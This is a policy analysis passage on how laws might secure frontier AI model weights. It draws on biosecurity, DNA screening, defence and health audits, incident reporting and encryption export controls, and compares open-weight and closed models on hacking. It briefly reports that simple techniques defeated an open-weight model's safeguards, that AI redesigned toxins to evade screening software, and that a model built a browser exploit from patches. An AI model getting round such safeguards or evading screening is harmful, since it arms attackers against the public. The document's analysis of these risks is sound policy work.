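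The "select agent" rules cover a list of about 60 organisms and toxins. A laboratory must register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) or the Agriculture Department, write a security plan, keep an inventory and admit inspectors. The FBI screens everyone who will have access, looking for problems such as serious criminal convictions or links to terrorism. Possessing a listed organism without registration can lead to prison. Since 2012, a top tier that includes anthrax and Ebola has had extra requirements, such as continually assessing whether staff are trustworthy.

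Laboratories may hold small amounts of a listed toxin without registering, but no amount of a live organism is exempt, because a single vial can grow into a large stock. Model weights are similar in that a thief needs only one copy, so a law to protect weights has to cover every copy, including those held by cloud providers and testing firms.

Between 2004 and 2010 the CDC received 727 reports of possible losses or releases. It confirmed no thefts and only one loss, a package that disappeared in transit. But there is no comparable count from before the rules, and a laboratory may not notice if an employee takes a few drops from a vial.

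Insiders and mistakes remain the weak points. The FBI concluded in 2008 that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at an army laboratory, had sent the 2001 letters. Ivins died before any trial, and a National Academies panel later found that the scientific evidence alone couldn't settle the matter. If the FBI was right, the attacker kept his access to anthrax for years under the rules Congress wrote in response to the attacks. In 2015 the Pentagon discovered that an army laboratory in Utah had spent more than a decade sending out live anthrax that it thought it had killed. Dead samples were exempt from the rules, so many recipients had no reason to take the precautions live anthrax requires.

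The list changes slowly. Officials must review it at least every two years, yet they did not add the SARS virus until 2012, nine years after the 2003 outbreak. A list of dangerous AI capabilities would have to change much faster to be useful.

The best measurement of how the laws of 2001 and 2002 affected research is a 2010 study by M. Beatrice Dias and colleagues in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They compared publications on anthrax and Ebola before and after the laws, using a common bacterium that wasn't on the list as a control. The number of papers on the listed organisms grew, and so did the number of new authors. But each million dollars of American funding produced far fewer papers, which Dias and colleagues describe as a two- to fivefold increase in the cost of the research. Authors also left the field more quickly than those in the control group.

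The rules probably don't account for the whole increase. Federal money for biodefence rose sharply after 2001, and some of it paid for new laboratories, which take years to produce results. Still, the study suggests that strict access rules can make research much more expensive without driving scientists away, at least while the government is paying for it. Restricting access to an AI model's weights might similarly slow down the developer's own safety researchers.

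### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Guarding vials helps less if someone can build the organism. In 2002 researchers at Stony Brook University in New York reported that they had made infectious poliovirus from DNA they had ordered by mail. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can reduce this danger by comparing each order with the genetic sequences of known pathogens and by checking that the customer has a legitimate use for it. The rules have moved slowly from voluntary practice towards law:

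| Date | Measure | Who has to follow it |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Screening protocol of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group | Its members |
| 2010, revised 2023 | US health department guidance | Nobody |
| 2024 | White House framework that tells federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that say they screen | Researchers with federal money, from April 2025 |
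| May 2025 | Executive Order 14292, which told officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days | Federal agencies |
| December 2025 | European Commission's proposed Biotech Act, with binding duties on sellers | Sellers in the EU, if adopted |
| Early 2026 | Bill from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar, under which the Commerce Department would make screening compulsory | Sellers in the United States, if passed |

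A milder House bill of 2025 would have had NIST write standards for screening without making anyone use them.

The funding condition gave sellers a commercial reason to screen without a new statute. But private buyers could still go to a seller that didn't screen, and the framework relied on sellers' own statements that they did. The condition was also easy to suspend. Trump's order did so within weeks of the date it was due to apply, and the 90-day deadline for a new version passed in August 2025 without one. In his AI Action Plan that July, Trump had called for enforcement to replace voluntary attestation, so the administration's stated aim was stricter than the rule it had suspended.

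There seems to be no official count of how many sellers screen. The consortium has estimated that its members account for about 80 per cent of the world's gene synthesis capacity, but this figure doesn't measure how well they screen. In an FBI-approved test, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered lightly disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. They reported in 2024 that 36 of the 38 companies they tried had sent the fragments. The disguise made these orders harder to catch than ordinary ones, but a company that screens should expect malicious customers to hide what they want.

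AI is making the lists go out of date faster. Microsoft researchers and colleagues reported in *Science* in October 2025 that AI tools could redesign known toxins so that screening software often failed to recognise them. They warned the software's makers before publishing, and after an update the programs detected about 97 per cent of the designs most likely to work. This is a good reason to let a regulator update technical standards without a new law, since a statute with a fixed list of sequences would have been out of date at once.

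### The seller that doesn't screen

A dangerous customer needs only one company to fill the order. Suppose ten companies each catch 95 per cent of dangerous orders, independently. The chance that all ten would refuse the same customer is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent, so a customer who tried them all would succeed about 40 per cent of the time. If an eleventh company doesn't screen, any customer who finds it can succeed, however well the other ten screen.

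Sharing warnings would help with the first problem. If a company that refused an order alerted the others, and they all then refused that customer, the customer would succeed only if the first company they tried missed the order, a 5 per cent chance. A customer could try again under another name, so the companies would also need to verify identities. Only a rule that covers every seller deals with the eleventh company, and that rule has to reach sellers abroad or stop their shipments at the border.

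Voluntary screening also puts careful sellers at a disadvantage, because they pay staff to examine suspicious orders and sometimes delay a legitimate customer. Like many British device makers, they therefore have a reason to support a statutory duty.

Users banned by one AI developer can likewise open an account with another. Developers could make this harder by sharing warnings and checking identities. But an open-weight model is like a seller that never screens, because anyone who has downloaded it can remove its safeguards and use it without an account. Model weights are also harder to stop at the border than DNA, because they can be downloaded from abroad rather than shipped in a parcel that customs officers can intercept.

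## Can compliance be checked?

Even if a rule covers every seller of synthetic DNA or every frontier developer, regulators still have to find out who is breaking it. A binding federal law covered the fertiliser depot that exploded in Texas in 2013, but the owner had never reported its stock. A common objection to statutory standards is that a binding rule is only as effective as the inspections behind it. American defence contractors and health providers are a good test of this objection, because both had binding security duties for years while mostly judging their own compliance.

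### Four ways to check

A regulator can accept a company's signed statement that it complies, rely on an outside assessor, send its own inspectors or use software that looks for flaws. In 2024 the Pentagon estimated that over three years a small contractor with sensitive data would spend about $37,000 to assess itself, or about $105,000 to have an accredited outside firm do it. Neither figure includes the cost of the safeguards themselves.

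| Method | Cost | Depth | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attestation | Lowest for the regulator | As deep as the company chooses | None |
| Third-party assessment | Nearly three times as much as self-assessment in the Pentagon's estimate | Documents, interviews and tests, usually at one point in time | Partial, since the company usually chooses and pays the assessor |
| Government inspection | High, paid from taxes or fees | Potentially the greatest, with legal powers and classified knowledge of attackers | Independent of the company, though agencies have interests of their own |
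| Automated scanning | Low per check | Only what software can detect, but as often as every day | Depends on who runs the scanner |

These methods detect different problems. A scanner will detect a missing software update within a day, but not a guard who lets strangers in. Each of the schemes from Mitch and colleagues combines several methods, but only the statutory one includes government penetration tests.

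### Defence contractors

Many defence contractors hold "controlled unclassified information", which isn't secret but still needs protection, such as some technical drawings. Their contracts require them to meet 110 security requirements written by NIST, but for years the Pentagon largely took their word that they did.

At the Secretary of Defense's request, the DoD Office of Inspector General then checked contractors directly. For its *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2019), auditors picked 26 of the 12,075 contractors with contracts worth at least $1 million. They dropped 17 because the contract had expired, involved no controlled unclassified information, or kept it on government systems. They found deficiencies at the nine that remained, in areas such as multifactor login, strong passwords and fixing known flaws.

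Nine companies are too few to show how common the problem was, and the auditors hadn't drawn a statistical sample. Still, full compliance was probably rare. If half of all contractors had been fully compliant, the chance of nine picked at random all falling short would have been 1 in 512.

The audit was at least as critical of the Pentagon. Its contracting offices had no process for verifying contractors' security and did not always know which contracts involved sensitive information. In one case, classified information stayed unprotected on a commercial cloud and a webmail server for almost two years.

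In September 2020 the Pentagon told contracting officers to start verifying compliance, but only for new contracts and extensions, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Protection of Military Research Information and Technologies*. Contractors had to report a score between −203 and 110, which most of them calculated themselves. One of them, MORSECORP, reported 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 a consultant it had hired told it the true score was −142, but it didn't correct the score until June 2023, three months after a government subpoena. In 2025 it paid $4.6 million to settle a lawsuit that a whistleblower had filed under the False Claims Act.

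That case counts against the strong form of the objection. A rule can have some force without routine inspection if lying about compliance is expensive and employees can profit from reporting the lie. But the government learned the truth more than two years late, and only because somebody reported it.

### The certification programme and its suspension

The Pentagon's longer-term answer was the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which it established in 2019 and planned to introduce in four phases:

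| Phase | Planned start | Main requirement | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 November 2025 | Self-assessment, with a yearly affirmation by a senior official | In force |
| 2 | 10 November 2026 | Certification by an outside assessor for most contracts with controlled unclassified information | Suspended |
| 3 | November 2027 | Government assessments for the most sensitive programmes | Under review with the rest of the programme |
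| 4 | November 2028 | Requirements in every applicable contract | Under review with the rest of the programme |

The Pentagon suspended the second phase of CMMC in July 2026, four months before it was due to start. SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) reports that government research had suggested the phase would drive many businesses out of defence work, and puts the cost to small businesses at more than $7 billion. BDO's *CMMC Phase II Rollout Suspension* explains that the contract clauses and the rule behind the programme remain in force. For now the Pentagon relies on self-assessments and a few government-led assessments.

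Certified companies were also scarce. Infonaligy's *Only 1,042 of 76,598 Companies Have CMMC Level 2 Certification* reports the count about six months before the deadline. One explanation is a lack of assessors. Experts told Host (2026), in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates*, that the programme needed thousands instead of around 100. ISI's *CMMC Bottleneck* attributes the shortage to unprepared contractors, because assessors were using only 8 per cent of their monthly capacity of 1,496 assessments. Infonaligy and ISI both sell services to contractors, but their figures are compatible. Few companies were ready to book an assessment, but if all the remaining 75,556 had been ready, assessing them would have taken more than four years at full capacity. Certificates last three years, so the earliest would have expired before the last company was certified.

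Contractors are giving themselves higher scores but have less confidence in them. Poireault (2026), in *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate*, reported on a survey of 302 contractors for CyberSheath, a company that sells compliance services. The average score rose from 33 in 2025 to 51, but the share of contractors who were very or extremely confident in their score fell from 89 to 65 per cent. The survey took place in May, when outside assessment still seemed certain, and that prospect may have made contractors check their scores more carefully and be more honest about them.

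Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon official in charge of the review, argues that a one-time assessment can't keep up with attackers. "Compliance doesn't equal security," she said in September, according to Harper. She wants continuous checks, which is a reasonable aim, but the Pentagon suspended outside assessments before it had a replacement. That left it relying mainly on the method that had failed in 2019. More than half of those who answered the Pentagon's request for comments supported the pause. *Cyber auditor sues Pentagon over pause on CMMC audit requirements* (DiMolfetta, Wilkers and colleagues, 2026) reported that an assessment firm sued in December, arguing that the Pentagon had bypassed the required public rulemaking. The firm has an obvious commercial interest, but a government that cancels audits at short notice will also find it harder to persuade people to train as auditors.

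### Health providers

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) of 1996 led to binding security rules for American hospitals, doctors, pharmacies and health insurers. Each must analyse the risks to its electronic patient records and reduce them to a reasonable level. Congress ordered periodic audits in 2009. The health department's Office for Civil Rights piloted the audits with 115 organisations and then, in 2016 and 2017, audited 166 providers and insurers and 41 of their contractors.

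These audits make better evidence than the Pentagon's because the office chose organisations at random from a range of types and sizes. It checked security at only 63 of the 166, however, and looked at documents without visiting. The HHS Office for Civil Rights' *2016-2017 HIPAA Audits Industry Report* (2020) gives the results:

| Duty | Providers and insurers that substantially met it | Contractors that substantially met it |
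|---|---|---|
| Analyse security risks | 14% | 17% |
| Reduce those risks | 6% | 12% |

Thirteen of the 63 organisations gave no evidence that they had seriously tried to analyse their risks. One document sent to auditors described a patient's prescription coverage rather than the organisation's risks. Many organisations had paid outside firms to do the analysis, but these firms often failed to meet the requirements too. Some organisations may have been more secure than their paperwork indicated, though risks are hard to manage when nobody has written them down.

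The same organisations did much better where outsiders could see the result. Of the 103 that the office audited on privacy, 75 had properly posted their privacy notice online. Public visibility seems to help, as with British device makers, but AI developers would feel little public pressure over protections for model weights, which outsiders can't see.

The audits then stopped. *The Office for Civil Rights Should Enhance Its HIPAA Audit Program* (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2024) found that they had covered only 8 of 180 requirements. Two of the eight concerned security, and none concerned physical or technical safeguards. The report concluded that the office's oversight of the programme had not been effective at improving security. Reported breaches affecting at least 500 people rose by 87 per cent between 2016 and 2022. Attacks also increased, so the rise doesn't prove that security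 got worse, but the audits could not have shown whether security had changed.

The office accepted most of the recommendations but cited its "financial and staffing limitations", according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2024). The rules covered roughly a million organisations, and each had about a 1 in 16,000 chance of a security audit in 2016 or 2017. The office also investigates complaints and breaches, but an investigation that follows a breach comes too late to protect the patients whose records were exposed. In February 2024 criminals got into Change Healthcare, which processes medical claims, through a remote-access portal without multifactor login. The breach affected about 190 million people. An audit of technical safeguards could have caught the omission cheaply.

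### Inspecting a handful of AI developers

An AI regulator would have fewer organizations to inspect. CISA's team once spent eight months testing a federal agency. At that pace, testing all six companies in the September accord each year would take four full-time teams. The work would be harder, though, because inspectors would need to understand both ordinary security and the machines that train and run models, and they would see trade secrets worth billions of dollars.

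Several kinds of organisation could do part of this work now:

- Accounting and certification firms already audit developers' general security, and the assessors accredited for defence contractors know NIST's 110 requirements.
- The NSA, CISA and military teams can imitate a skilled attacker, but have few staff to spare.
- Federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, have secure buildings and staff with clearances.

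These auditors lack a suitable standard. Frontier developers commonly offer business customers a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate. In a SOC 2 audit, an accountant tests controls that the company has described. Under ISO 27001, the company decides which parts of its business the certificate covers and explains which controls it has left out. A developer could therefore obtain both honestly and still be far from SL3.

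NIST's requirements for defence contractors are more specific, and RAND included them in its SL3 benchmark, so existing assessors could check part of SL3 now. The rest, such as the interfaces through which staff use the weights, would need new test methods. SL5 has only a draft standard. The companies that must hire an outside auditor by 31 December will therefore have to agree with the auditor on what to measure.

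CAISI is the obvious candidate to coordinate this, but it is small. Congress set aside up to $10 million for it in fiscal 2026, about an eighth of what Rosen and Covino propose. There seems to be no official count of its staff. If a specialist costs $300,000 a year with overheads, an invented but plausible figure, the full $10 million would pay for 33 people, and CAISI already has to test models and write guidance. It also has no legal power to enter a developer's premises. A statute that made CAISI the regulator would need to provide several times as much money.

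The pool of experts is small too. By the time the study of California's law by Ziosi and colleagues appeared in November 2026, one of its writers had moved to Anthropic, another to the state office that collects incident reports, and one of its advisers to OpenAI. Nothing suggests that these moves affected the study, but an inspector may well be checking a former or future employer.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

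Auditors paid by the companies they audit, such as payment-card scanning vendors, have a reason to be lenient. Standards can slip even without bribery, because companies can shop around for an auditor and the people a lenient audit would harm have no say in the choice.

The best evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there hired and paid their own auditors, who routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied 473 factories. For about half, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had a second team repeat some of the measurements. False reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent, and the factories then polluted less. Measuring emissions is much simpler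 than judging a security plan, but all three changes would be easy to copy when there are only a few developers to audit.

American financial auditing uses weaker remedies. In 2002, after Enron collapsed, Congress barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to companies they audit, required the lead partner to rotate every five years, and created a board to inspect auditors. Companies still choose and pay their auditors. In 2023 the board's inspectors found that auditors had lacked sufficient evidence for their opinion in 46 per cent of the audits reviewed, though the board had picked some of those audits because they looked risky. Illinois's AI law similarly limits financial ties between auditors and developers but lets developers choose their auditor.

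The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that under the June order the NSA's director both sets the threshold for a covered model and decides which models cross it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It proposes using federally funded research centres to test what models can do. These centres don't depend on developers' money, and their agreements with the government restrict outside work. They could also assess how well a company guards its weights, which the proposal doesn't cover. However, they would still depend on the Pentagon, their main customer, which buys AI from the companies they would assess.

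California lawmakers want to station independent auditors inside AI companies, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026). A resident auditor sees how a company works every day, rather than what it prepares for a visit, but may come to think like its employees. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits this risk by moving its resident inspectors to another plant after at most seven years.

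Government penetration tests would not depend on the choice of auditor and would measure results instead of paperwork. If a team reaches the model weights, the company can hardly argue that its security plan was adequate. A failed attempt is weaker evidence that the plan works, because a foreign intelligence service might have more time or better tools. The tests therefore work best alongside an assessor who checks the safeguards one by one, and a regulator must be able to make the company fix what the team finds.

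## What compulsion costs in speed, competition and cooperation

A company forced to fix its security spends money and loses research time, which probably matters more in a race. Nobody seems to have published a full estimate of what SL4 or SL5 would cost a frontier developer. The best public evidence is Anthropic's 2024 estimate that its ASL-3 protections would occupy roughly 5 to 10 per cent of its employees, counting security and related work. For a hypothetical developer with 4,000 employees who cost $500,000 each and annual revenue of $10 billion, that would be $100 million to $200 million a year, or 1 to 2 per cent of revenue. Isolated buildings and special hardware for the higher levels would add to that.

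The loss of speed is harder to estimate. Engineers have to wait for approvals and can't copy weights to a convenient machine, and the draft SL5 standard may rule out training one model across several sites. Suppose a developer is three months ahead of a rival that progresses at the same pace. If strict security slows the developer by 10 per cent, its lead shrinks by about three days a month and lasts 30 months. If security slows it by 30 per cent, the lead lasts only ten months. But a successful theft could end the lead immediately. The SL5 Task Force's plan partly addresses this problem by having a developer prepare the protections now and accept most of the slowdown only if it has to switch them on.

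### Small companies

Fixed costs take up a larger share of revenue at small companies. The Pentagon estimates that an outside assessment costs $105,000, or $35,000 a year when spread over three years. For a defence contractor with $1 million in annual sales, that is 3.5 per cent of revenue, not counting the cost of any safeguards.

Small suppliers have been leaving defence work. GAO reported in 2021 that the number of small businesses with Pentagon contracts fell by 43 per cent between 2011 and 2020, although the Pentagon spent more on small businesses over the period. The certification programme can't have caused that decline, because it did not enter contracts until November 2025. The government's habit of combining small contracts into large ones contributed, and earlier security clauses may have too. The forecast that certification would drive many more small suppliers out remains untested,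 because the Pentagon suspended outside assessments before they became compulsory.

Privacy law provides clearer evidence. In a 2022 study of Google's app store, Rebecca Janßen and colleagues found that the EU's data-protection regulation led about a third of apps to leave and roughly halved the number of new ones. Many of the apps that left had few users, which limited the harm to the public, but the drop in new apps is a real loss.

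Legislators can reduce these burdens with tiers and exemptions, which Mitch and colleagues call proportionality. The revenue threshold in the state AI laws already works this way. But exemptions can leave gaps in security. The intruders who reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026 came in through companies that label data, and a law that covered only large developers would not have bound those suppliers directly. A developer could instead keep its small suppliers away from its most capable models, so that the suppliers need fewer safeguards.

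Federal rules for suppliers are spreading beyond defence. Starks (2026), in *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data*, reported in October that civilian contractors would soon have to follow NIST's security standards and report breaches within 72 hours. Officials had proposed an eight-hour deadline in January 2025.

### Do companies tell a regulator less?

Companies hide a good deal even when reporting is voluntary, though supporters of voluntary cooperation expect them to be more open with a partner than with an inspector. In 2022 the FBI spent seven months secretly inside the servers of the ransomware group Hive, where it could see whom the group had attacked. Only about 20 per cent of the victims had reported the attack to law enforcement.

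Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022. According to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026), concerns after major attacks, including the one on Colonial Pipeline, led to the move from voluntary to mandatory reporting. The act will require companies that run critical infrastructure to report a serious incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours.

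The law bars officials from using a company's incident report as grounds for enforcement against it, and bars anyone from using the report as evidence in a lawsuit. If a company doesn't report, CISA can demand information, issue a subpoena and ask the Justice Department to go to court. Officials may pass what they obtain by subpoena to a regulator or prosecutor, so a company is usually safer if it reports first.

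More than four years later, there is still no evidence of whether this works, because the duty has not begun. CISA proposed the rule in April 2024 and missed the legal deadline of October 2025. According to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026), the final version went to the White House on 1 October 2026 and was still there on 10 November. Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA.

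Industry's objections explain part of the delay. The law firm Wiley's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* lists disputes over which companies and incidents the rule should cover, how fast companies must report and what records they must keep. Duplication is a fair complaint, since the Homeland Security Department counted 45 federal reporting requirements already in force in 2023, run by 22 agencies. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the new rule to the existing ones, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). The cost to each organisation looks modest, at roughly $400 a year, based on CISA's 2024 estimate of $1.4 billion over 11 years for about 316,000 organisations.

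Aviation has kept incident reports separate from punishment for much longer. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a Virginia mountain after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, and all 92 people aboard died. Six weeks earlier a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

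The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a safety reporting programme in 1975. Pilots had reason to distrust a programme run by the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the FAA handed the reports to NASA, which has no power over pilots. NASA's analysts may call a pilot with questions before they remove the names and return the identifying part of the form. The FAA can't use the reports for enforcement, except for accidents or crimes. If it learns of a reported mistake in another way, it can still record a violation. But it normally waives the penalty if the mistake was unintentional, the pilot reported it within ten days, and the FAA had found no other violation by that pilot in the previous five years. NASA has received more than two million reports.

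That number doesn't show how many reports pilots would have made without the protection. A change in Danish law is a better test. In 2001 Denmark made reporting compulsory for air traffic controllers, but also confidential and free from punishment. Naviair, which runs Danish air traffic control, received more than 900 reports in the first year, compared with about 15 the year before. Most of the increase came from minor events that controllers had rarely reported. Reports of aircraft flying too close together are easier to compare, and they rose from about 15 a year to between 40 and 50. If the true number of these events stayed the same, controllers had previously left about two thirds of them unreported.

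Fear of punishment therefore suppresses reports, but Denmark responded by requiring reports and legally protecting those who made them, not by making reporting voluntary. Openness also depends on how the regulator behaves, as the American chemical companies' candour with CISA showed.

An AI law could copy this arrangement, with one body receiving protected reports and another punishing developers that hide incidents. Anonymity would be harder to preserve. There are many airlines, so removing one's name from a report hides its identity, but there are so few frontier developers that a technical description may immediately identify one. The receiving body might have to share the warning but withhold most details of the incident. The protection should also cover only the report, because a company that left its weights unguarded for a year shouldn't escape a fine by reporting it.

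### Encryption: a rule that weakened security

American export controls on encryption are a warning about using compulsion to control a dual-use technology. Banks and shops needed encryption to protect payments, but foreign governments and criminals could use it to hide messages from American intelligence. In the early 1990s the law treated strong encryption as a weapon, so companies needed a licence to export it. From 1992 officials gave mass-market software quick approval if its secret keys were 40 bits or shorter.

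The browser company Netscape offered its American customers 128-bit keys but had to give most foreign customers a separate version with 40-bit security. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, and so doubles the work of trying them all. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a 128-bit key has 2⁸⁸ times as many.

The 40-bit limit soon gave little protection. In August 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez broke a message protected by Netscape's export version in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a student at Berkeley, broke another 40-bit key in three and a half hours.

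Foreign companies sold the strong encryption that export controls kept American companies from selling abroad. A 1999 study led by researchers at George Washington University found 805 encryption products from 35 other countries, at least 167 of them with strong encryption. The controls therefore cost American companies sales without keeping strong encryption from foreign buyers who looked for it. They probably helped American intelligence for some years, because many people used whatever encryption came with their software, but the value of that help is secret.

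The government raised the limit to 56 bits in late 1996 for companies that promised to develop ways for officials to recover keys. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that broke a 56-bit key in under three days. In January 2000 the government let companies export retail products with keys of any length to most countries after a single review.

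The weak settings remained in web software long after the rule had gone. In March 2015 researchers announced FREAK, an attack that let someone between a browser and a website trick the two into using an old export setting, although both supported stronger ones. That setting relied on 512-bit keys of a different kind, which are secure only if a large number is hard to factor. Researchers could break one in about seven hours with roughly $100 of rented computing. At first, more than a third of secure web servers with browser-trusted certificates were vulnerable. Two months later a related attack, Logjam, affected 8.4 per cent of the million most popular websites.

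The comparison has limits, because the encryption rules weakened products, while a statutory security standard would make developers protect their model weights better. The encryption rules are more like the export letters of June 2026, since both restricted who could have a product. Among the proposals for AI, the closest parallel is requiring developers to build in access for officials. A shutdown switch, for example, would need strong protection, or an attacker might use it to turn off a model that hospitals depended on.

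Officials also left a limit in the encryption rules unchanged while computers improved, and AEI worries that prescriptive rules for AI could go out of date in the same way. Outcome-based rules can too, as the chemical programme's unrevised guidance showed. A regulator that sets exact limits should review them every year and, when it changes one, require companies to remove the old setting. Nobody required this for export encryption.

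### What open-weight models leave to protect

Foreign encryption made the export limit easy to avoid, and critics raise a similar objection to guarding AI models. They argue that American developers could spend hundreds of millions of dollars protecting their weights, and attackers could still download comparable Chinese weights a few months later.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this gap with an index of general abilities. It takes an open-weight model's score and finds the first day a publicly available closed model had reached it. Hacking ability needs separate tests. AISI published comparisons in July (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*) and on 8 December (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Barry uses a cyber index from the research group Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months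 behind on cyber*.

| Ability | Open-weight model | Gap behind closed models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, best overall | Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | 93 days on 3 December | Raschka |
| General, best American | Amazon Ergo | 177 days on 3 December | Raschka |
| Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 (China) | 4 months | AISI, July |
| Attacks on simulated networks | GLM-5.2 (China) | Almost 7 months | AISI, July |
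| Cyber index | GLM-5.3 (China) | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| Attacks on newer simulated networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | About 5 months, from June to the release of its weights in November | AISI, December |

The gap is about three months for general abilities and four to seven months for hacking. AISI measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025, but its December results suggest the gap has stayed roughly the same since July.

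Two Republican committee chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, consider even that too optimistic. In their joint report of 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China rejected the assumption that Chinese models remain "safely six months behind" in areas such as cybersecurity. They cited an American developer's finding that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, could build complete attacks about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, released five months earlier. They therefore differ from Barry by only a month or two, and the bigger change is in what open-weight models can now do.

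The developer was Anthropic. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that simple techniques defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. Anthropic sells a competing product, but the American government's testers also judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking. According to the chairmen, removing the safeguards altogether costs a few thousand dollars in computing.

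### What a few months are worth

Fasano and colleagues report that organisations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software in the five months before GLM-5.3 arrived. If a thief had copied Mythos Preview's weights in its first week and passed them on, defenders would have lost most of that head start.

After someone finds a flaw, maintainers must fix it and users must install the update. A published fix can show attackers where the flaw is. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published for Firefox but not yet sent to users. For about $1,000 of computing, the model built an attack that could read a user's files as soon as the user opened a web page. The attack worked on six recent releases. A delay therefore helps much more if software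 companies use it to shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it.

The published gaps also understate what a thief could gain, because they are measured from the closed model's public release. Suppose a developer keeps a model to itself for three months after training, then releases it, and an open-weight model matches it five months later. A thief who copies the weights on the day training ends has them eight months before anyone could download an equivalent. AISI estimated in February that the length of cyber tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would more than triple in those eight months.

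The gap may be short partly because American developers have not protected their models well enough. Anthropic alleged that major Chinese developers had copied American models through fraudulent accounts, and according to the chairmen, federal investigations found the same. If so, better checks on ordinary accounts would slow the development of the open-weight models, but a rule that covered only the theft of weights would not. Nobody has measured how much more slowly these developers would progress without copying.

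### How far a national standard reaches

An American statute can bind developers in the United States, but it can't make Zhipu or Moonshot withhold their weights. Zhipu is already on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts what Americans may sell to it but does not stop them from downloading its models. A purchasing ban would also do little when companies use the models without paying for them. Airbnb and DoorDash told investigators that they had no commercial agreements with Chinese developers and had paid them nothing, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Airbnb runs its customised Chinese models on servers in the United States, where they help with about 80,000 customer exchanges a day.

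Attackers can use the same models. The chairmen cite public reports that an intruder broke into several of South Korea's largest banks in September and October with a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. No American rule on protecting model weights could have prevented these break-ins. The remedy was ordinary security at the banks, which governments can require or support separately.

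Mozilla, which develops open-source software and favours open models, says in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) that Washington debated a ban over the summer and decided against it. The chairmen propose narrower limits that would keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and they want American developers to offer better open-weight models, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). Better American models could help companies that now depend on Chinese ones, but an American open-weight model close to the frontier would shorten the delay gained by guarding closed models. Before paying for such a model, the government would need to decide which capabilities were too dangerous to publish.
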